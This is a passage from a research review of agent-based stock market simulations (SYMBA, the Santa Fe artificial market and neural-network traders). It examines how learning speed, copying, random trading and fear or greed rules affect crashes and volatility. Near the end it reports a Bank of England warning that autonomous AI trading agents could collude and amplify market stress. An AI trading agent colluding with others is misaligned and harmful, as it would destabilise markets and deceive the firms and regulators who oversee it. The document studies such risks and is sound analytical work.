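Scholl and colleagues measured the link between the mix and price stability. Over a simulated run of 200 years, the wealth of the three strategies explained 79 per cent of the variation in volatility and 33 per cent of the variation in mispricing, the gap between price and fundamental value. Volatility and mispricing both increased with the wealth of trend followers and decreased with that of value investors. The most volatile periods came when value investors had suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich.

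Other models also link strong trend following to unstable prices. *A Microeconomic Finance Model with a Multi-Asset Market and a Multi-Investor Heterogeneous* (2026) proves that prices are stable near fundamental value if investors mostly trade on value, or if trend following is weak enough and other conditions hold. When trend following exceeds a critical strength, prices enter lasting cycles. The mix of traders also affects prices in markets where language models run the traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), markets of Llama 3.1 70B traders had severe bubbles, while markets of the newer Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to fundamental value. In several markets that mixed two models, mispricing was between the levels each model produced alone.

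If the same holds in SYMBA, its markets should become calmer over time, because agents with a low ρ end up with more of the money. Bankruptcies could work against this by leaving fewer agents to trade. Lussange and colleagues could check this by comparing the wealth that low-ρ and high-ρ agents hold each year with volatility, as Scholl and colleagues did for their strategies.

The largest gap is in the evidence on bubbles. Lussange and colleagues describe the balance between fundamentalist and chartist trading as one of the greatest known sources of bubbles, but they don't report mispricing, only volatility, crashes, trading volume, spreads and bankruptcies. They could easily calculate mispricing, since the simulation stores the share's true value for every day. The gap between price and true value, divided by true value, would measure a bubble's size, and the number of days until the price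 returns to true value would measure its duration. Rutkauskas and Ramanauskas reported both for their Q-learning market in 2009.

These measurements should separate overpricing from underpricing. Scholl and colleagues' value investors can sell short and can borrow to take positions several times larger than their wealth. SYMBA's fundamentalists can do neither, so they probably have less power to stop a bubble than to end a slump.

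## Learning speed, trading horizon and crashes

Lussange and colleagues fixed much of the mix of strategies when they drew ρ, but they varied learning speed directly. In SYMBA, agents that learn faster cause more crashes, while agents that trade more often mostly make daily prices less volatile.

### Doubling the learning rate

Lussange and colleagues doubled the learning rate β in both learning algorithms for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the 500 agents, which raised the range of those agents' rates from 0.05–0.20 to 0.10–0.40. They ran each setting 20 times. As the proportion of fast learners grew, the number of crashes rose strongly, while volatility over one week, one month and six months stayed about the same. The proportion of bankrupt agents barely increased, although the researchers had expected faster learning to bankrupt more of them.

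In *Stock price formation*, Lussange and colleagues also multiplied every agent's learning rate by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 and found the same pattern, so the extra crashes don't depend on having fast and slow learners in the same market.

Both papers plot the crash counts as curves but don't state the numbers. The closest published number is from Lussange and Gutkin's tick-size simulations, which averaged 1.86 (± 0.61) crashes per run, or about one every 1,550 trading days.

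### Why fast learners act together

One top-ranked forecast raises an untried action's probability to about 37 per cent at β = 0.1 and 61 per cent at β = 0.2. In the 2019 experiment, where β ranges from 0.025 to 0.5, the probability rises to 13 per cent at the lowest value and 94 per cent at the highest, so the fastest learners almost always repeat whatever worked last.

They also forget quickly. Suppose an agent has learned over several years to choose one action 90 per cent of the time in a certain state. A single hindsight correction in favour of another action cuts that to 59 per cent at β = 0.1, 37 per cent at β = 0.2 and 12 per cent at β = 0.4.

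The effect on the price depends on how many agents change their behaviour at once. Suppose 100 agents hold shares and are equally likely to sell, hold or buy in the current state, so about 33 sell. The price falls, and the hindsight correction makes selling more likely. The next time these agents are in that state, about 56 will sell if β is 0.1, 73 if it is 0.2 and 91 if it is 0.4. Each seller offers all its shares, so the order book can become one-sided and the price can drop sharply.

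Actual runs are less uniform, because agents have different horizons and classify the same day as different states. But they all learn from the same price history, and after a long fall most will have learned to sell. A high β has much the same effect as a high sensitivity to profit in Brock and Hommes's model, where traders also converge on the rule that did best last time.

SYMBA's pricing formulas limit how far the price can fall in a day, so a crash needs a wide spread the day before. To cause crashes, faster learning must either widen the spread or unbalance the book on days when the spread is already wide. Lussange and colleagues don't report the spread for these runs, so it is unclear which happened. They also changed β in both algorithms together, so the crashes could come from faster changes in forecasts, in trades or in both.

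### More crashes at the same volatility

Lussange and colleagues attribute the flat volatility to liquidity. In their view, fast learners send orders at prices that follow recent market conditions more closely, which makes it easier for others to trade.

Part of the explanation is that the volatility figures are averages over the whole run, and a crash affects few of the windows being averaged. A sudden fall of 20 per cent appears in only four of the one-week windows in a run of 2,875 days. Volatility in those four windows jumps to about 11 per cent, but the average for the run, which is probably near 2 per cent, rises by only about 0.01 percentage points, so five extra crashes would hardly show on a graph.

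The six-month volatility figure is harder to explain this way, because a crash stays in the window for half a year. If the price doesn't recover, each crash adds roughly 0.2 percentage points to an average of about 9 per cent, so five extra crashes per run would add about one point, which should be visible. If six-month volatility really stayed flat, either there were few extra crashes, the price recovered quickly, or the rest of the run became calmer.

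The bankruptcy figures are consistent with prices recovering quickly. A one-day fall of 20 per cent bankrupts only agents already close to their drawdown limits, but several lasting crashes in a row would bankrupt many. Lussange and colleagues could settle the question by plotting the average price path in the weeks after a crash and recalculating volatility without those weeks.

The number of crashes can also multiply when the worst days become slightly worse, even if the average day stays the same, because a fall of 21 per cent counts as a crash and one of 19 per cent doesn't.

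### What 20 runs can show

At 1.86 crashes per run, 20 runs contain about 37 crashes. If crashes were independent, that total would typically vary by about six in either direction by chance. Twenty runs would then be enough to detect a doubling of the crash rate, which would be about 3.5 standard errors above the baseline. A 50% increase would be borderline, at 1.9 standard errors.

Crashes are probably not independent, because one crash can leave the order book short of buyers and cause another. If that made the number of crashes per run three times as variable, even twice as many crashes would be only about two standard errors above the baseline.

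Crashes increased both when more agents learned fast and when all agents learned faster, and the agreement between these two comparisons makes the direction of the effect credible. The size of the effect is less certain, as is whether crashes rise steadily with the learning rate or suddenly above some threshold. More runs would help and should be feasible, given that Lussange and colleagues ran 24,000 simulations to calibrate the model.

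### Slow and fast learning in the Santa Fe market

An older model, the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market, had already linked learning speed to unstable prices. *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) describes the model, in which 25 agents divide their money between a share with a random dividend and a safe asset that pays fixed interest. Each agent has 100 forecasting rules. For example, a rule might forecast that next period's price plus dividend will be 96 per cent of today's if the price is above its recent average and low relative to the dividend.

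The conditions in these rules use 12 yes-or-no tests of the market. Six are fundamental tests that compare the price with the dividend. Four are technical tests of whether the price is above its average over the last 5, 10, 100 or 500 periods. The last two are controls, one always true and one always false, so agents gain nothing by using them. Agents forecast with the rules that have recently been most accurate. From time to time, a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, replaces their worst rules with altered or combined copies of better ones.

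Arthur and colleagues ran the market 25 times at each of two learning speeds, for 250,000 periods per run. When the genetic algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average, few shares changed hands and the price settled close to the rational-expectations price, which would result if all investors forecast correctly and knew that the others did too. When the algorithm ran every 250 periods, temporary bubbles and crashes appeared, trading volume roughly tripled, and rules with technical conditions became common.

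The standard deviation of returns was almost identical at the two learning speeds, 2.1002 and 2.1007, but excess kurtosis rose from 0.01 to 0.34 with faster learning. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and rises as extreme values become more common. As in SYMBA, faster learning made extreme moves more common without changing the typical size of a move.

Arthur and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs that reinforce one another. If several agents happen to adopt trend-following rules at about the same time, their buying prolongs the trend and makes the rules accurate. When new rules are rare, agents who forecast close to the rational price outweigh the few trend followers, whose rules then fail and disappear.

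In the Santa Fe experiments, learning speed is mainly how often new rules appear, whereas in the other model it is β, which sets how far one outcome changes an agent's behaviour. The closest Santa Fe equivalent of β is the weight agents give to a rule's latest error. Arthur and colleagues found that turbulent periods clustered more strongly when they raised this weight, because agents switched rules more readily and each switch could set off others.

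Arthur and colleagues consider the faster learning speed more realistic, but the 2014 review *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* lists the rapid arrival of new strategies as one of the model's defects.

### A fault in the mutation rule

The most serious criticism came from Ehrentreich (2002), who rebuilt the model in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined* and found that its genetic algorithm added conditions to the rules whether or not the conditions were useful.

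For each fact about the market, a rule either requires it to be true, requires it to be false or ignores it. Mutation changes some of these settings at random. In the original program, a mutated setting had a two-thirds chance of switching from ignoring its fact to using it, or the reverse. The designers believed that this kept the number of conditions steady, but it does so only when rules use half of the available facts. If rules use only 10 per cent of them, then of 100 mutated settings, 10 are in use before the change and about 63 afterwards.

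The genetic algorithm ran four times as often in the fast market, so the fault added conditions to rules there about four times as often. More technical conditions would have appeared in that market even if they had been worthless. The control facts could serve as a check, because the fault adds them to rules as readily as technical conditions, but the graph that Arthur and colleagues offer as evidence compares only technical conditions in the two markets.

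Ehrentreich wrote a mutation rule without the bias and removed contradictory conditions. At every learning speed, agents eventually stopped using any conditions. To check that they could still learn, he gave them dividends that followed a regular pattern, and they then used conditions to forecast better and earn more. He concluded that the original dividends contain no lasting pattern, so the agents were right to ignore the conditions.

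The prices changed too. The table sets his results beside those that the original designers published in 1999:

| Rules renewed every | Version | Standard deviation | Excess kurtosis | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 periods | Original | 2.135 | 0.072 | 0.355 |
| 1,000 periods | Corrected | 2.084 | 0.004 | 0.244 |
| 250 periods | Original | 2.147 | 0.320 | 0.706 |
| 250 periods | Corrected | 2.141 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
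| 20 periods | Corrected | 2.229 | 0.050 | 0.876 |
| 1 period | Corrected | 3.397 | 9.046 | 1.359 |

Fast learning still destabilises the corrected market, but only at much higher speeds. The similarity to SYMBA also weakens. Extreme moves no longer occur at 250 periods, and when learning is fast enough to make them frequent, the standard deviation has risen by more than half.

LeBaron, one of the original designers, reviewed Ehrentreich's later book on the model in 2009 and accepted that the technical trading result depended on the mutation rule. He also pointed to two findings in the book that complicate this correction. Technical rules seemed to make smaller forecast errors than the rules Ehrentreich compared them with, and much of the movement away from them may be genetic drift, in which rules spread or vanish by chance when none has a clear advantage. In noisy financial data, a rule's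 accuracy may be a poor guide to its quality. The earlier spread of technical rules and their later disappearance are therefore both weak evidence of whether they worked.

The dispute also affects whether traders would choose to learn fast. Ehrentreich reports that Joshi, Parker and Bedau calculated that each agent in the original market did best by renewing its rules about every 100 periods, even though everyone was poorer when all agents did this. In the corrected market, fast learners gained only at the start, while the price was still approaching its rational level. Lussange and colleagues compared the ρ and the gestures of SYMBA's best and worst agents, but not their learning rates, so whether fast learning is profitable in SYMBA is still unknown.

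The Santa Fe fault is a reason for caution about the SYMBA result. Faster learning also magnifies any error in the learning rule, and SYMBA's program may have its reward bands reversed.

### Shorter horizons

In other experiments, the researchers made agents trade more often by cutting their investment horizon from between one week and six months to between one and two weeks, about a ninth of the usual average. They varied the share of agents affected from 0 to 100 per cent. Lussange, Palminteri and colleagues (2019), in *Mesoscale impact of trader psychology on stock markets*, presented this change as delay discounting, the tendency to prefer rewards that come sooner. Lussange and Gutkin later presented it as a model of higher-frequency trading.

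Neither label fits well. A person who discounts delayed rewards gives less weight to later profits, but these agents give every profit full weight and close their positions earlier. Real high-frequency traders often hold shares for seconds rather than a week, and Lussange and Gutkin acknowledge that they calibrated the model to daily data.

In both studies, as more agents had short horizons, daily price changes became smaller, one-week volatility fell, trading volume rose strongly and the spread narrowed. But six-month volatility increased, and the price rose or fell for more days in a row. Bankruptcy rates stayed the same. Both papers conclude that short horizons make the market more stable and lower its "general volatility", but this holds only for short periods.

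The crash figures don't clearly support that conclusion either. Lussange and Gutkin report an average of 2.86 crashes per run (± 0.97) in these simulations, one more than in their tick-size experiment, but they don't break the figure down by the percentage of short-horizon agents. If the market with normal horizons averaged 1.86 crashes here too, the other markets must have averaged about three.

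### Why fast trading and fast learning differ

Agents with short horizons place more buy and sell orders. They must sell when their horizon runs out, whatever they forecast. If all 500 agents always held shares, about 14 would have to sell each day with normal horizons and about 70 with short ones. The timing of these sales depends on when each agent bought, not on what it has just learned, so buyers can find sellers even when most agents forecast rising prices. The sellers then have cash to buy again. A higher learning rate doesn't add these orders, and it makes the existing orders more alike.

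Short horizons also bring forecasts closer to the current price. When a share climbs by 10p a day, a trend follower forecasts a rise of £1 to £3 over 20 days, but only 35p to £1.05 over seven days. Agents that trade against their forecasts therefore place orders nearer to the market price, which narrows the spread and reduces the largest possible move the next day.

This limit may also explain the longer runs of rises and falls. Suppose the fundamental value of a £100 share jumps by £5.90, the average jump in SYMBA. The price would take at least six days to catch up if the highest bid can be £1 above the market price, and at least 24 days if it can be only 25p above. Trend followers look for slow, steady rises like this, so the price may overshoot, which would help explain the higher six-month volatility.

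Agents with longer horizons also learn from older feedback. With a horizon of 65 days, an agent learns today from a decision it made three months ago, while an agent with a seven-day horizon learns from last week's. A high β makes the 65-day agent react strongly to market conditions that may no longer hold. It can overcorrect, like someone who makes large turns of the tap on a shower that takes a minute to respond and gets water that is too hot, then too cold.

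But short-horizon agents also learn more often. The hindsight correction runs every 2.3 days for a seven-day horizon and every 5.1 days for a 65-day one. Cutting the horizon from 65 days to seven more than doubles the number of corrections, much as the other experiments doubled β. If crashes did increase with short horizons, the extra learning could have caused the increase while the extra orders kept daily prices stable. Lussange and colleagues could separate the two effects by shortening the horizons without making corrections more frequent.

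## Imitation, random trading, fear and greed

Fast learners can end up sending the same orders because they learn from the same prices. Lussange and colleagues also changed how similarly SYMBA's agents behaved by programming some of them directly. In separate simulations, a group of agents copied another agent's orders, traded at random, sold out of "fear" or bought out of "greed". Because this behaviour was programmed, the simulations can show how it affects a market, but not whether learning traders would adopt it on their own.

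### Copying the richest or the poorest agent

Each day, Lussange and colleagues identified the agent with the most valuable portfolio. The next day, a fixed proportion of the 500 agents (0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent) sent the same order that agent had sent, if they could, while the rest kept learning and trading for themselves. For comparison, the researchers also ran markets in which the copiers followed the poorest agent that wasn't yet bankrupt. They ran each setting 20 times.

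| | Copying the richest agent | Copying the poorest solvent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | Rises strongly, but hardly at all below 50 per cent copiers | Same pattern, with a larger rise |
| Crashes | Rise steeply | Rise more steeply |
| Trading volume | Falls drastically | Falls, but less |
| Spread | Narrows up to 60 per cent copiers, then widens slightly | Narrows, then nearly doubles at 80 per cent |
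| Bankrupt agents | 22.76 per cent on average, whatever the proportion of copiers | Above 70 per cent once more than 20 per cent copy |

The text of the 2024 paper describes a drastic fall in trading volume when agents copy the richest agent, but its summary table lists "much larger trading volumes" for the same experiment. The table is probably wrong, because Lussange and colleagues also report a fall in their 2019 account, and their explanation for the crashes depends on volume falling.

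The researchers admit that nobody would deliberately copy the poorest investor. If more than 70 per cent of agents are bankrupt, fewer than 150 of the 500 are still trading, so some of the extra crashes in these runs may come from the small number of traders rather than the copying.

### A book with orders on one side

Lussange and colleagues attribute the crashes to a lack of matching orders. When most agents try to sell, or most try to buy, few find a trading partner and volume collapses. Agents that can't trade also can't adjust their portfolios.

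A rough calculation shows why the proportion of copiers matters. Suppose half of all agents hold shares and half hold cash, all orders are the same size, and one in three independent agents trades on a given day. If the richest agent sold yesterday, every copier with shares sells today.

| Copiers | Sellers | Buyers | Sellers per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83 | 83 | 1 |
| 20% | 117 | 67 | 1.75 |
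| 40% | 150 | 50 | 3 |
| 60% | 183 | 33 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 217 | 17 | 13 |

Raising the share of copiers from 0 to 40 per cent adds two sellers per buyer, and raising it from 40 to 80 per cent adds ten. The number of possible trades falls from 83 to 17, so a few low bids can set the price.

By this calculation, a market with 40 per cent copiers has three sellers for each buyer, yet volatility barely changed at that level, possibly because the copied agent seldom trades. An agent that holds each purchase for about three months, a typical horizon, sends roughly 90 orders in a run, or one every 32 days. The papers don't describe what copiers do on the other days. If they wait, most of the market is idle most of the time, which would by itself explain much of the fall in volume.

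The one-sided order book also doesn't explain why prices fell on average when more than half of the agents were copying. A wave of copied purchases should empty the selling side and push the price up, just as a wave of sales empties the buying side and pushes it down.

The researchers also do not explain why bankruptcies stayed level when agents copied the richest agent, a result they call remarkable. Perhaps many copied orders went unmatched, and an unfilled order costs nothing. Agents that had already sold would also have been holding cash when the price crashed.

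### What makes an agent "best"

The copied agent, the richest in the market, is meant to represent a renowned investor, but it may not be a good trader, because agents start with very different wealth. The simulation draws each agent's cash from a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of £10,000. It draws each agent's shares from a similar one-sided curve with a spread of 100 shares, which are worth £10,000 at the opening price. If negative cash draws are treated as positive, the median agent starts with about £15,000 and the richest of the 500 with about £48,000.

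A median agent would therefore have to more than triple its money to become the one that others copy, even if the richest agent's wealth did not change. Good traders might manage this over ten years, but for much of the run the "best" agent may be one that started rich. The poorest agent typically starts with less than £1,000, enough for a few shares.

This weakens the conclusion that following a renowned investor harms the market, because the copiers may have been following an agent of ordinary skill. The point about one-sided order books still holds, since it depends on how many agents send the same order, not on whether the order was good. To test whether following a skilled investor harms the market, the modellers could rank agents by percentage return over the past year or give them all the same starting wealth.

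Starting wealth could also affect volume. The papers don't specify whether a copier matches the number of shares in the original order. If it does, most copiers couldn't afford the richest agent's purchases and would send no order. That might be why volume fell further in markets where agents copied the richest agent than in markets where they copied the poorest.

### Random traders

Lussange and colleagues then replaced the same proportions of learning agents with noise traders, which trade at random. Crashes became much rarer and nearly vanished once noise traders made up more than half of the market. Volatility measured over a week, a month and six months fell, and trading volume rose very strongly. The average proportion of bankrupt agents dropped from 23.22 per cent (about 116 agents) with no noise traders to 18.84 per cent (about 94) when they made up 80 per cent of the market.

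Random traders rarely all want the same thing. If 400 of them are each equally likely to buy, hold or sell, about 133 will want to buy and 133 to sell, with a typical difference of about 16 between the two numbers. With 400 copiers, the rough calculation above gives 217 sellers and 17 buyers. Both experiments removed the same number of learners, so the loss of learners alone can't explain the crashes in the copying experiment. The experiments differ in whether the replacement traders act independently.

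The spread widened as random traders joined, but this need not cause more crashes. Under SYMBA's pricing formulas, a crash requires both a wide spread beforehand and too few buyers near the current price, and random traders supply buyers every day.

A more stable price isn't necessarily more accurate. Random traders ignore jumps in the share's true value, so if they make up 80 per cent of the market, the price may take longer to reach the new value. That would fit the finding that runs of rising or falling prices lasted more days, especially the rising runs. This surprised the researchers, who expected the extra buy and sell orders to make the price change direction more often. Without figures for mispricing, it is unclear whether prices became less accurate as they became more stable.

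The result also depends on how the random agents price their orders, which the papers do not report. If these agents bid and ask close to the current price, they keep it stable by design. Random prices spread over a wide range could have moved it much more.

### Fear and greed

In their study of trader psychology, Lussange and colleagues gave between 0 and 100 per cent of agents a rule that overrides the trading algorithm on about one day in five:

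- A fearful agent sells if volatility is high, its own cash is low, or nobody traded the day before, whatever its forecast.
- A greedy agent buys if it forecasts a rise, whatever the volatility or trading volume.

As the share of fearful agents rose, crashes became much more frequent and the spread widened. Volume rose slowly and bankruptcies stayed about the same. As the share of greedy agents rose, crashes became far less frequent, the spread narrowed and volatility fell over every window. Bankruptcies almost halved when more than 80 per cent of agents were greedy. The researchers call the effect of greed counter-intuitive and don't offer a mechanism, but three seem plausible given the model's rules.

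Fear depends on volatility and trading volume, which are the same for all agents, so a sharp fall leads many fearful agents to sell within days, and their sales raise volatility further. Greed depends on each agent's own forecast. After the price falls below fundamental value, agents that rely on their own valuation forecast a rise, and greed makes them buy even in a turbulent market with very little trading, when fearful agents are selling and buyers are most needed.

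The two rules also have opposite effects on the spread. Suppose the price is £100 and an agent forecasts £106. A greedy agent buys, with a neutral bid of £100. A fearful agent may sell despite its forecast, with a neutral ask of £106, because SYMBA's sellers ask for the higher of the forecast and the current price. Many such asks would widen the spread, which lets sellers accept lower prices the next day. Fear therefore adds sellers and increases how far the price can fall.

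A greedy agent in SYMBA can buy shares only with the cash it has, whereas greed is dangerous in real markets because traders can borrow to buy more. The agent also sells when its horizon runs out, which gives it cash to buy again later.

The study's measure of stability also favours greed, because it counts crashes but not equally sudden rises. Greedy agents made long runs of rising prices more likely, which could mean bubbles, but Lussange and colleagues leave those to future work. "Greed" may also be a misleading name, since an agent that buys whenever its forecast is favourable and ignores panic could equally be called disciplined.

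### Do traders learn to herd?

SYMBA's agents couldn't learn to copy one another even if copying were profitable, because they see only the market's prices and volumes, not individual orders, and copying isn't among their actions. They can come to act alike only by learning the same things from the same price history. The policy tables are mixed evidence of this, since the worst agents' tables were more alike than the best agents'.

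Herding could be tested more directly by measuring the agents' orders. The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, a standard tool for studying herding among fund managers, takes the gap between the proportion of traders who are buying and the usual proportion, then subtracts the gap expected by chance. Suppose 100 SYMBA agents send orders on one day, and 70 of them are buying when the usual figure is half. The gap is 20 percentage points, of which chance alone would produce about 4, so the herding measure is 16 points. The modellers could calculate this for every day of an ordinary run, with no copiers, and see whether it rises with the learning rate. They would have to use orders rather than completed trades, because every completed trade has one buyer and one seller.

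Other research does show learners joining a herd under certain conditions. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which some traders always follow the direction of the last period's trading, because a bonus for following momentum outweighs any losses. Other traders care only about profit and can trade with the herd for one period, trade against it, or stay out. Each position carries a fee.

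The price change that trading causes in period *t* is

*I*ₜ = λ*h* *D*ₜ₋₁ + λ*w*(*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ₋₂)

where *h* is the size of the herd, *w* is the number of riders minus the number betting against them, *D* is the direction of trading (+1 or −1), and λ is the price change caused by each unit of orders. If the direction hasn't changed, the second term is zero, because new riders' purchases cancel out the sales of riders who are leaving. A rider then profits only from the herd's predictable orders. When riding pays, learning draws more traders into it, and the market can tip into a state where many of them ride and periods of stress last longer than the herd alone would make them. Learners make the herding worse in this model, but the modellers put the original herd there.

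Learners can also act alike without copying one another. In the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti, whose views are their own and not the bank's, describe a simulated investment fund whose investors must decide whether to withdraw their money. The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive everyone withdrawing. Investors run by large language models never withdrew from a strong fund, but their decisions were unpredictable when its condition was middling.

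The explanation is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. Suppose that withdrawing always pays £1, while staying pays £2 except in the one round in ten when the fund defaults and pays nothing. Staying therefore pays £1.80 on average. If an agent with a learning rate of 0.3 sees two defaults in a row, its estimate for staying falls from £1.80 to £0.88. It then prefers to withdraw, and because it rarely stays again, it has few chances to correct the estimate. Sooner or later every agent has such a run of bad luck, and they all end up stuck on withdrawing.

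SYMBA's agents should be less prone to this trap, because their hindsight correction also covers actions they have stopped taking. But every agent's correction uses the same price history, which makes another kind of shared mistake more likely.

Some experiments point the other way. In *Emergence from Emergence* (2025), all the traders share a single learned policy that takes each trader's preferences as an input, and traders with different preferences learned different roles. *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem*, which has nearly the same subtitle and is probably a later version, describes these roles. Traders who discount future rewards heavily accept poor prices to trade at once, while more patient ones leave orders waiting in the book for others to trade with. The modellers did not assign these roles, but they did give the traders different preferences, so a shared policy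 seems safe only as long as its users' preferences differ.

The evidence on language models is also mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on such models, cites simulations in which similar prompts led to correlated trading, and others in which optimistic beliefs spread among up to 1,000 agents and produced bubbles. It also cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. However, explicit instructions to maximise profit could lead the models in those experiments to herd when herding was profitable.

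Private information can make agents more alike. When Anand and colleagues gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate signal about the fund's condition, the models' beliefs converged and they tended to make the same decision. The signals gave them a reason to choose between two equally plausible outcomes. The Q-learning investors ignored the signals and kept withdrawing.

### The regulators' concern about similar models

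Financial authorities worry that firms will use similar AI models that all sell at once in a crisis. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. The danger was still hypothetical then. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, though he listed herding among the potential risks.

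The Bank has since moved from monitoring to experiments. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). One of these experiments is *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It places language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers, compares them with agents that follow fixed rules, and looks for what makes their behaviour correlated. The project was still under way in June 2026.

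That month the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), argued in *Agents of change* that AI agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, and that markets may need the equivalent of circuit breakers or kill switches. She also reported that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In the same month, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI.

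The Bank of England's warnings became more pointed in autumn 2026. In October it was considering a stress test of AI's effects on finance (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month the committee's assessment examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

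The market figure that comes closest to supporting these concerns is the ECB bulletin's estimate that trading based on machine learning makes up 60 to 70 per cent of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets. This figure measures something different from the threshold in SYMBA, where copying destabilised the market once more than half of the agents did it. SYMBA's copiers all sent the same order on the same day, whereas the ECB figure covers many firms with different aims and includes programs on opposite sides of the same trade.

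It matters how often these programs trade in the same direction at the same time, especially on bad days. The survey of trading agents found no study that applied the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, or any similar one, to live trading by AI agents, and none that recorded coordination between agents at different firms in a real market. To measure this, supervisors would need order records that show which orders came from AI agents and, ideally, which model each agent used.

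## Neural-network traders in order-book simulations

SYMBA's agents store their policies in tables, and their market matches orders once a day. The AI traders that worry regulators often use neural networks and can trade at any moment. The main studies of such traders haven't repeated SYMBA's experiments on learning speed or copying, so they neither confirm nor refute its results about crashes. But they suggest that a learning trader's effect on prices depends heavily on what it is rewarded for and on whether it supplies or takes liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price).

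### What a neural network changes

A SYMBA agent uses a table that treats its 27 market situations separately, so what it learns in one doesn't help it in the other 26. A neural network is a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, and its inputs are measurements such as the price and the agent's holdings. Similar inputs usually give similar outputs, so the agent has some basis for acting in situations it has never met. One update can also change the agent's behaviour in many situations at once.

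Three algorithms recur in these studies:

- A deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of values.
- REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, here with a neural network producing the preference scores.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

PPO limits how much each update changes an agent's policy, whereas in SYMBA a single good forecast can change a policy drastically. If crashes happen because many agents change their behaviour sharply at the same time, PPO agents should cause fewer than SYMBA agents.

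Most of these simulations also match orders continuously. A limit order supplies liquidity by waiting in the book until someone accepts its price, while a market order takes liquidity by trading at once at the best available price.

### Different goals, recorded prices

The simplest way to see what a reward does is to give several traders different rewards and the same prices. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, did this with hourly prices of three crypto assets, AAVE, ETC and SUI. Each hour, a trader can move one step up or down between having no money invested, half and all of it. Its basic reward is the next hour's return after trading costs, divided by recent volatility, with a penalty for being invested during a market crash. The researchers then adjusted this reward to create three types:

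- The "rational arbitrageur" pays extra penalties for volatility and for frequent trading.
- The "manipulator" earns a bonus for every change of position and gives little weight to later rewards.
- The "herd-follower" earns a bonus for being invested after prices have risen and for being out after they have fallen.

The researchers trained each type with both DQN and REINFORCE. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs, to find which signals influenced each type most.

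| Trader | Most influential signals | Hours in which it lost more than 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Rational arbitrageur | Fall from the 7-day high, return of the other two assets, time of day | A moderate number |
| Manipulator | Short-term volatility, time of day, its own position | Fewest, but in the longest spells |
| Herd-follower | Price change over 24 hours, price change over 4 hours, time of day | Most, but in short spells |

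The herd-follower's signals are expected because its bonus depends on recent price changes, and they show that the network learned what it was rewarded for. Time of day probably influences all three because volatility at its daily peak, between 13:00 and 15:00 UTC, is 1.6 to 1.7 times its lowest level.

The losses in the last column are the traders' own. Each type trained alone on recorded prices, so its orders didn't affect the market, and the "manipulator" is just a trader inclined to trade often. The number of bad hours also depends on how much of its money a trader has invested. A fully invested trader loses more than 2 per cent whenever the price falls by more than that, but a half-invested one does so only when the price falls by more than 4 per cent. Aldridge and colleagues don't report average investment levels, so the herd-follower may simply have had more of its money invested.

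The manipulator's long spells of losses are even weaker evidence, because the researchers judged their length by eye and the clearest case came from a single stretch of about 50 hours around a major crash. The number of runs is also unclear, since the paper's methods section describes averages over five random seeds but its results section describes one training run per configuration.

DQN learned faster than REINFORCE from the same amount of data, but it switched abruptly between policies, while REINFORCE changed more gradually. On AAVE and SUI, the rational trader that used REINFORCE learned to stay out of the market. Aldridge and colleagues treat this as a failure caused by the strong penalty on volatility. A trader with no position earns zero, which is better than any strategy that loses more to penalties than it gains from trading. If all traders in a real market learned to stay out,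 there would be fewer buyers in a crisis, but recorded prices can't show that effect.

Aldridge and colleagues conclude that regulators should target behaviour such as herding and excessive turnover instead of limiting volatility in general. They call their results motivating evidence, not formal tests, and say the natural next step is to put all three types in a shared order book.

### A learner that watches other traders

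*StockMARL* (Zou and Siebers, 2025) put one DQN learner among 34 traders with fixed rules: 5 random buyers, 7 day traders, 6 momentum traders, 6 risk-seeking traders, 7 risk-averse traders and 3 that follow the majority. All could trade four American shares (Apple, Meta, ExxonMobil and Visa) once a day. The learner observed what the others did and how well they performed. Its reward combined many measures, including win rate, profits and long-term return, with deductions for putting too much money into one share and for erratic trading.

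In the test period, the learner gained 9.3 per cent on average, less than the random buyers (14.7 per cent) or the risk-seeking traders (16.8 per cent). Its results varied much less, with a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the random buyers and 19.0 for the risk-seeking traders. The paper's conclusion gives the learner's return as 15.9 per cent, which contradicts its results table.

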